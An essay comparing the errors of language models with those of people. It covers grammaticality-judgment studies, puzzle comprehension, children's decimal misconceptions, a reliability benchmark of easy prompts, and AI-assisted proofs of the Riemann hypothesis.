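The fullest dispute about equal treatment of people and models concerns grammar, where two groups of researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same material since 2023. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) used 80 English sentences, ten for each of eight points of grammar. Half were ungrammatical. For example, "the trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen later" lacks a verb such as "won" after "hired".

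They asked two versions of GPT-3 and the ChatGPT of February 2023 whether each sentence was grammatically correct, and repeated every question ten times. These models are now history. Since half the sentences were grammatical, the published rates also determine each model's sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), where a negative c means a lean towards "yes":

| Model | Answered "yes" | Accuracy | d′ | c |
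|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 60.0% | 59.0% | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 89.1% | 55.6% | 0.64 | −1.30 |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 0.45 | −0.69 |

All three models were about equally poor at telling the sentences apart, but their response biases differed widely. A neutral criterion would have raised accuracy by at most seven points, so the "yes" bias masked little ability on this test.

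Dentella and colleagues also tested 80 native speakers, ten for each point of grammar. The people did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones. Unlike the models, they also became more accurate as the sentences were repeated.

The models changed their answer from one presentation of the same sentence to the next about 22% of the time. Dentella and colleagues had expected them to be at least as stable as people, because models don't get tired or distracted. But at these models' default settings, software chose each word partly at random. If a model answers "yes" with probability p each time, independently, it will change its answer between consecutive trials with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 22% when p is 0.875. This instability partly reflects the random setting, and it doesn't explain the low accuracy. When the researchers counted only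 each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose to 85%.

### Matched sentences

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether it has learned the grammar. They gave each sentence a partner that differed only in the relevant point and compared the surprisal of the two:

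S(sentence) = −Σₙ log p(wₙ | earlier words)

A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the lower surprisal. Both versions of GPT-3 scored at or near 100% on seven of the eight points. The exception was sentences like the one about the trophy, and people had judged only 47.1% of those correctly. People had also accepted a sentence more often when the models gave it a lower surprisal relative to its partner (correlations of −0.74 and −0.67).

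Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. Some people accepted all the pronoun sentences, including those that used "themselves" for one person, as many speakers do. 43% of people accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which were wrong according to the key. Such answers may reflect real differences between speakers rather than mistakes.

Finally, four models received the same instructions as people, to reply C for correct or N for not correct. The "yes" bias disappeared in all but the older GPT-3 model. Both GPT-3 models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored people when graded with the original answer key.

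In *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the first group answered that this was a different test, because people had judged one sentence at a time while the models were scored on comparisons. If surprisal reveals grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for the other. The group also found that some of the scoring was lenient. For example, the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" was marked correct.

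Choosing between two sentences is easier than judging one. Under signal detection theory, the best accuracy is Φ(d′/2) for single sentences and Φ(d′/√2) for unrelated pairs. Someone who is right 76% of the time on single sentences should therefore be right about 84% of the time on pairs. But models that are right 60% of the time on single sentences should reach only 64% on pairs. Most of the models' improvement on pairs must therefore come from matching the sentences, which raises the question of whether matching is legitimate.

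### Why a threshold may not exist

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, defended matching with a simple model of how sentences arise. A writer has a message m, and either expresses it grammatically or makes an error. Suppose an error has a small probability ε and could take any of K equally likely forms. Then, approximately,

P(grammatical sentence) = P(m) × (1 − ε)

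P(same message with one error) = P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε/K

In a matched pair, P(m) cancels, so the first probability is K/ε times the second and only the error affects the ratio. With two unrelated sentences, the ratio also includes P(m₁)/P(m₂), which can easily outweigh the error. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

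The theory therefore predicts good results on matched pairs and poor separation overall. Hu and colleagues tested it on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B were right on about 80% of the English pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, the AUROC never exceeded 0.75, even with corrections for length and word frequency. This is a good answer to the demand for a threshold, because a model could learn the grammar well and still not have one. But it doesn't show that these models learned the grammar well, and they got about 20% of the English pairs wrong.

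Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, raised a different objection, that one can't tell from a rise in surprisal what is wrong with a sentence. They took sentences such as one about craving a glass of "cold water" and changed the ending to "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears" (odd but possible) or "cold laptops" (nonsense). In all eight models they tested, the nonsense endings raised surprisal more than the ungrammatical ones did. In seven of the eight, the odd but possible endings and the ungrammatical ones had similar effects.

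That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't undermine matched pairs, because replacing "water" with "laptops" changes the message. The results fit the theory of Hu and colleagues fairly well. Researchers still disagree about whether preferring the grammatical sentence of a pair amounts to knowing that the other is ungrammatical.

Written answers suggest that the form of the question mattered a great deal. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, also tested the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it to rate 2,355 sentences or choose the better of two, and checked whether it favoured the sentences that linguists favour. Across 148 grammatical contrasts, it agreed with linguists 89% of the time overall. In an earlier study of the same contrasts, ordinary speakers agreed with linguists 95% of the time.

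ChatGPT had scored 57% on yes/no questions in the same month. The sentences were different, and averaging many ratings lets even a small preference count as agreement. Still, Qiu and colleagues used the model's own replies, so their result doesn't depend on interpreting its probabilities.

### A larger model, and people who can't reread

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, repeated the yes/no test on four of the eight points of grammar with Google's Bard and ChatGPT-4. Bard was smaller than the ChatGPT they had tested before but did about as well. ChatGPT-4, which was much larger, was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for people. It was right on 93.5% of the grammatical sentences, which implies about 67% on the ungrammatical ones, where people did better. It also changed its answer between consecutive trials slightly more often than people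 did (12.5% compared with 9.6%).

The human average may not be comparable with ChatGPT-4's score. The original experiment gave each point of grammar to ten people, so the four points in the follow-up should involve 40 people, but the follow-up reports 80. Its human average may cover all eight original points, while ChatGPT-4 was tested on only four. ChatGPT-4 may also have had an advantage because the sentences were already online.

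Dentella and colleagues conclude that models still aren't sensitive to grammar in the way people are. They attribute people's errors to limited memory, distraction and fatigue, which can cause mistakes even in people who know the grammar. They don't excuse models' errors this way, because there is no clear theory of what models can do and what limits them. It's fair to ask for evidence before excusing an error, but the lack of a theory is a reason to leave the cause of a model's error open rather than conclude that the ability is missing.

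A second exchange shows how much the human baseline depends on the test. In 2024, Dentella, Leivada and colleagues reported that people understood short puzzle statements better than models did. In one puzzle, Cleo kissed Alice, Mary kissed Alice, and Mary kissed both Cleo and Alice. The expected answer to "Was Mary kissed?" is "no".

Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, gave the same puzzles to 120 people. Half saw the statement and question together, and half had to answer after the statement had gone. The results for one-word answers were as follows:

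| Respondent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People in the original study | 90% |
| People who could reread | 85.2% |
| People who couldn't reread | 73.0% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 100% |

People had particular trouble with verbs such as "kiss" and "hug", presumably because someone who kisses another person often gets a kiss back. Bard and Gemini had trouble with the same verbs, so their errors look more like an ordinary inference that the answer key ruled out than a failure to follow the sentence.

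Leivada and colleagues reply that taking the statement away handicaps people but not models, which have the whole prompt available while they answer. This is correct, and the fairer human score for a direct comparison is 85.2%, above GPT-4's and below o1's. The lower score still shows that people who can solve these puzzles fail more of them under a restriction that has nothing to do with grammar.

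Goldberg and colleagues also asked people to rate seven sentences that the 2024 study had used as examples with a clear right answer. For five of them, the average rating was on the opposite side of the scale's midpoint from the expected answer. (The paper counts six, but one of those averages was 3.76 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is on the expected side of the midpoint, 4.) People tended to accept "More people have been to Russia than I have", although it compares a number of people with nothing. A model that accepts this sentence makes a mistake about a comparison that people also tend to make.

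Using models to check the answer key wouldn't settle such disputes. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) warns that the checkers would be the same kind of system as the models being tested, and finds that using them makes such benchmarks easier for language models.

### Children's rules for decimals

The 9.11 question has an unusually good human baseline. University of Melbourne's *Prevalence and Persistence of Misconceptions* reports on 3,204 Australian pupils who were asked to choose the larger number in 30 pairs of decimals. It labels pupils "longer is larger" if they generally picked the decimal with more digits, and "shorter is larger" if they generally picked the one with fewer.

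| School year | Expert | Longer is larger | Shorter is larger | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 74% | 9% | 13% |
| 5 | 24% | 46% | 14% | 16% |
| 6 | 31% | 33% | 19% | 18% |
| 7 | 48% | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| 8 | 60% | 11% | 13% | 17% |
| 9 | 65% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 70% | 5% | 8% | 18% |

Most of these pupils weren't guessing. The test includes five pairs in which the shorter decimal is larger, such as 4.8 and 4.63, and five in which the longer one is larger, such as 0.75 and 0.5. Scores on the two sets can combine in 36 ways, but Steinle and Stacey found in *A Longitudinal Study of Students' Understanding of Decimal Notation* that 72% of tests had one of three combinations: all ten right, or one set entirely right and the other entirely wrong.

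Several misconceptions lead pupils to choose the longer decimal as the larger one. The University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* describes "whole number thinking", in which a pupil reads 4.63 as 4 and another 63 of something, and expects 4.10 to come after 4.9. About 35% of pupils think this way in Year 4 and about 3% in Year 10, according to the university's *Whole Number thinking*. Other pupils understand that the digits after the point stand for part of a whole, but read 0.12 as 12 tenths.

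Pupils who choose the shorter decimal as the larger number do so for different reasons. Some know that tenths are bigger than hundredths and conclude that 0.4 is more than 0.83. Others know that 1/3 is more than 1/4 and conclude that 0.3 is more than 0.4. Pupils with either idea would usually say that 9.9 is more than 9.11, so this correct answer is also weak evidence that a pupil understands decimals.

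Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's argument that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8 matches whole number thinking almost exactly, but it also fits a pupil who reads .11 as 11 tenths. Comparing 9.8 and 9.011 would distinguish these two ways of thinking. A whole number thinker would still compare 11 with 8 and choose 9.011, while the other pupil would read .011 as 11 hundredths and correctly choose 9.8.

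The match is much weaker for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which got three of Sandoval's five pairs right even with the worse prompt. A pupil with that score would probably be recorded as unclassified, as 10% to 15% of pupils were in each year of the Australian study.

### Whether the same error has the same cause

Even an exact match between the model's errors and a pupil's wouldn't show that they had the same cause. Whole number thinkers haven't connected decimals with fractions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet evidently had, since it correctly expanded 9.11 into tenths and hundredths before giving the wrong answer.

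Addition provides a clearer example. A child who writes 14 + 58 = 612 has written the 12 from 4 + 8 in full instead of carrying the 1. Models also make carrying errors, and sometimes line up the columns wrongly. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), these two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors in adding long numbers, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. But the models' misalignments seem to have a different cause from a child's. They often came and went at regular intervals as the numbers got longer, which suggests that they depend on how software groups digits into tokens.

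Evidence on whether models process numbers as people do is also mixed. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models' representations of numbers show distance and size effects like those in people. But the Llama model that Levy and Geva tested was no better at comparing numbers that were far apart than numbers that were close together.

The argument from equal treatment requires only one case of a reasoner who makes the error, and there are thousands among pupils. It doesn't require the model to be like the pupil, so whether their errors share a cause matters less here. A shared cause would matter to someone who also wanted to credit the model with whatever understanding the pupil has.

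### What happens after someone explains the rule

A common reply is that people correct such errors once someone shows them the rule, and there is some evidence for this. At one Melbourne school, two teachers gave their classes a couple of lessons on what decimals mean. About three months later, the number of students classed as experts in those classes had risen from 27 to 38 out of 47. In two classes whose teachers hadn't found time for the lessons, it stayed at 19 out of 40. The trial was small, and the classes weren't randomly assigned.

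Ordinary schooling works less well, and many people go years without correcting these errors. A pupil who followed "longer is larger" had a 44% chance of following it again on the next test, about eight months later on average. Of the pupils who tested as experts and were tested again, one in five did not test as experts on a later test. In another study that Steinle and Stacey describe, 13% of more than 500 trainee teachers chose 0 as larger than 0.6.

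Models also improve with explanations. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that models judge grammar better when they first receive an explanation of the relevant rule. But an explanation in a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

Further training is a closer equivalent of a lesson, but the evidence on it is less encouraging. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Alice puzzle, it learned the puzzle but still failed a close variant. Steinle and Stacey describe something similar in pupils. Some learn to compare decimals digit by digit from the left, but when one number runs out of digits, as with 0.45 and 0.453, they guess or fall back on their old rule. The successful lessons may have had better results, but the pupils took the same kind of test before and after, so their scores don't show whether they could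 use decimals for anything else.

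## Whether the failures persist in the strongest models

Developers have since replaced most of the models described so far. The newer models usually answer the best-known questions correctly, but they may have seen those questions in training. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, therefore wrote new questions for *Humanity's First Exam*. They gave 544 easy prompts, 316 of them with an image, to 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2.

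### Easy prompts that models had failed

Kelly and colleagues began with social-media posts about elementary errors, used them to define 23 basic skills and wrote "seed" prompts for each skill. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and in another it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A seed had to be simple, require no expertise and make a failure look absurd. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries. The researchers then wrote variants of each seed that changed names, order or layout but not the logic, and kept only the variants that also made some model fail.

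Next, four people tried to solve every seed using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. Kelly and colleagues dropped a family if fewer than three of the four people solved its seed. After a further check for ambiguous prompts and wrong reference answers, 136 families of four prompts each remained.

Because of this selection, the scores don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. The bias is probably milder for the newest models, since 16 of the 18 came out after the prompts were written, so nobody chose the prompts to make them fail. The selection raised human scores, because it removed the questions people had found hardest. People were right on 80.3% of the 315 original seeds and on 90.8% of the 136 that were kept.

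### At least once and every time

Each model answered each prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, its accuracy on a single try is c/6. Kelly and colleagues also calculate what would happen if someone drew four of the six answers at random:

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the four answers is right, and pass^4 is the chance that all four are. With five right answers out of six, pass@4 is 1 but pass^4 is 5/15, or one third.

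Two further measures cover a whole family, with j numbering its four prompts:

family pass@4 = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − pass@4ⱼ)

family pass^4 = ∏ⱼ pass^4ⱼ

Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right, and family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are. Family pass^4 is so strict that one wrong answer among the 24 a model gives to a family cuts its score for that family from 1 to one third.

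The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and all had a family pass@4 of 100%. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%.

The top five models' score of 85.8% implies that their errors mostly recur on the same prompts. Family pass^4 requires 16 right answers, four to each of four prompts. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. If all its errors were independent, it would pass only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). If it instead always repeated its answer to a given prompt, the extra tries would make no difference and it would pass 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴), which is much closer to what the top five scored.

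The table makes the same comparison for individual models. The third column assumes that all 16 answers are independent. The fourth column is the baseline that Kelly and colleagues use. It is based on the measured pass^4 for single prompts and assumes only that failures on different prompts are independent.

| Model | One answer right | All 16 right, if all answers were independent | All 16 right, if prompts were independent | All 16 right, measured |
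|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

A model that lacked a skill would tend to fail all four prompts in a family, so its measured score would be well above the baseline in the fourth column. For the strong models the difference is only two to four points, so failing one prompt barely predicts failing the others. Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, scored more than twice its baseline, which looks more like missing skills.

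Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had only one troublesome prompt. Reasoning models similarly solved some versions of the Alice puzzle and failed others, but the two patterns may have different causes. Most of the families here use images, and one image can be harder to read than another. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three prompts together produced only 11. That prompt probably contains something difficult, since models from three companies failed it.

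Nobody has tested people by the same standard. A person who is right 90.8% of the time and makes independent errors would get all 16 answers right in only about one family in five. Real people would probably do better because they too would repeat some answers, but Kelly and colleagues had each person try a seed only once.

### Images, text and thinking time

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the 5,552 wrong answers by cause. It attributed 73% to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the sorting and gave the same cause in 84% of cases. These shares mainly describe the weaker models, because the two weakest produced about a third of the wrong answers and the five strongest produced only 9%.

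People had less trouble with images than with text. On the original seeds, they were right 84% of the time on vision prompts and 76% on mathematical and algorithmic ones. On the seeds that survived, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and algorithmic prompts. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. The clearest remaining failures in these models are therefore in visual perception.

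Two smaller groups of errors are closer to those in earlier models. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise, much as models did with the edited puzzles of Malek and colleagues. The second group is 132 slips in simple text procedures, 111 of them by the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result but reported a different final answer.

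Extra thinking helped far more with text than with images. When Kelly and colleagues changed Gemini 4 Carbon's thinking setting from high to low, its family pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic prompts, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. By writing out its steps, a model can catch a mistake in counting letters, but it presumably can't recover a detail it missed in a picture.

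Gemini 4 Neon did as well on its low thinking setting as on its highest, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra scored 18 points lower on low. This may be because Neon still used an average of 787 thinking tokens on low, compared with 14 for Astra. Providers count these tokens differently, but a gap that large suggests that "low" means very different amounts of thinking. Most of Gemini 3.6 Flash's improvement came from going from no thinking to low. Its family pass^4 was 8.0% with no thinking, 36.6% on low and 44.7% on high.

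### Comparison questions in the exam

Only two of the 20 categories in the final set are mainly about comparison. "Mathematical and quantitative reasoning" covers magnitudes, comparisons and units, and "sorting and ordering" covers arranging lists by size or alphabetically. Each has 20 prompts, and Kelly and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for either.

The scores for the larger mathematical and algorithmic group, which includes both categories, still limit the possible number of errors. At its highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra had a family pass^4 of 98.3% on the group's 40 families. Since one wrong answer lowers a family's score by two-thirds, 98.3% corresponds to exactly one wrong answer out of 960. Astra therefore made at most one error among its 240 answers to the prompts about comparing and sorting. By the same reasoning, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon each made errors in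 only one of the 40 families.

That is impressive on prompts chosen because other models had failed them, and it agrees with the car-wash and engineering results, in which the best models had almost stopped making the original error. But it depends on thinking time, since Astra scored 57.2% on the same 40 families on its low setting. Averaged over all 18 models, the higher settings raised family pass^4 by 21.6 points on sorting and ordering, so quick answers to such questions evidently still go wrong. The gain on quantitative reasoning was only 4.9 points. The models may already have done well there on the low setting, or made errors that thinking didn't fix.

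### The argument from mathematical success

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the code compiles, it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accept it.

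OpenAI had already released hundreds of results in October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson mentions in *Shtetl-Optimized* that the proof came with a Lean certificate. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP three days after the Riemann proof. VP ≠ VNP is a 1970s conjecture about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need.

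A system that produces a valid new proof must be able to make long chains of valid inferences about new material, because one invalid step ruins a proof and the system had no existing proof to copy. Comparing two decimals takes only one or two inferences, so such a system can't fail at it for lack of general reasoning. With the ironic title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) mocks a 2021 phrase that dismissed language models as mere repeaters of text. In an earlier post, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about critics who accept each new success and immediately demand a different one.

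The argument is strong against the view that these systems have no general procedures at all. It's much weaker against the claim the Alice experiments still support, that models don't use such procedures reliably, because a system that can reason well enough to prove a theorem may not always do so. The proof also isn't evidence about GPT-4's mistakes in 2024, because GPT-4 proved no such theorem.

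One objection is that people deserve part of the credit. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result amazing but points out that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work over several months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. This objection is fair for the Riemann proof but weaker for OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

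De Toffoli and Duede also object, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that a real proof must give people insight and that these proofs don't. Even if they are right, the inferences are still valid, and the argument from mathematical success depends only on their validity.

### Success with a checker

A proof checker also changes what a system needs in order to succeed. A wrong attempt costs only time, because the checker rejects it, so being right at least once is enough. Suppose a proof has n steps, the system gets a step wrong with probability e, and it can try each step up to r times. If the tries are independent, it completes the proof with probability

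P(complete) = (1 − eʳ)ⁿ

If a checker catches every wrong step and the system gets up to 20 tries at each one, a system that is wrong half the time would complete a proof of 10,000 steps about 99% of the time. Without the checker, it would have practically no chance. Someone who asks a chat assistant which of two numbers is larger gets one answer and no checker, so even a far more accurate system will sometimes give a wrong answer.

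The formula leaves out the hardest part of mathematics, finding steps that lead to the theorem, so a checker alone doesn't explain these proofs. But it does show how one system could prove a famous theorem and still get an easy question wrong.

Models that succeed by having their work checked may not do as well on tasks where nobody can check it mechanically. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In their first trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the trial with better models, which could do better.

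*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes that this unevenness arises because some mental functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so a model that learns from records of behaviour gets little training in them. One of the paper's examples is metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, which a model would need to notice a doubtful comparison. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test".

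If that is right, models should improve faster on most comparison questions than on open-ended tasks, because the answers can be checked. A developer can generate a million pairs of decimals, mark the answers automatically and train a model on the results. The difference between checkable and open-ended tasks therefore doesn't excuse a model that gets the 9.11 comparison wrong, and it suggests that such errors should disappear with training, as this one largely has. Models may improve more slowly on questions that can't be marked automatically, such as whether two sentences use a word in the same sense, on which even dictionaries and annotators disagree, or whether an errand has a requirement that nobody stated.

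### Reliability as a separate property

Kelly and colleagues cite the Riemann proof in their introduction and see no conflict between it and their results, because they treat peak ability and reliability as different properties that need different tests. Someone can accept every proof and still want to know how often a model gets an easy question wrong, so testing reliability separately isn't the goalpost-moving that Aaronson complains about.

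Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which tests agents on multi-step tasks, found only small overall gains in reliability over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The gains were moderate in highly structured settings and barely visible on open-ended tasks. The agents' confidence came to match their accuracy more closely, but they did not consistently get better at telling which tasks they would fail.

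Reliability on the simpler prompts of *Humanity's First Exam* has risen quickly. Family pass^4 was 54.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 79.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 86.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol. None of these three models was used to select the prompts, so selection is unlikely to explain much of the rise.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because the models succeeded at least once in nearly every family. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model counts as having succeeded in a family if it solves any one of the four prompts, even if it fails the other three every time. On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six tries.

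Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors recurred when it was given the same prompt again. It answered 97.9% of single prompts correctly at least once in four attempts (pass@4) and 97.5% correctly in all four (pass^4), so it got almost every prompt either always right or always wrong. Its 73 wrong answers must have come mostly from about 11 prompts. Asking Astra the same question again would therefore rarely expose an error.

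Some of those 11 prompts may have faulty reference answers. Claude Fable 5.2 judged 3% of all wrong answers to be possibly correct or defensible. If these were spread evenly over the 18 models, they would include about nine of Astra's 73 wrong answers.
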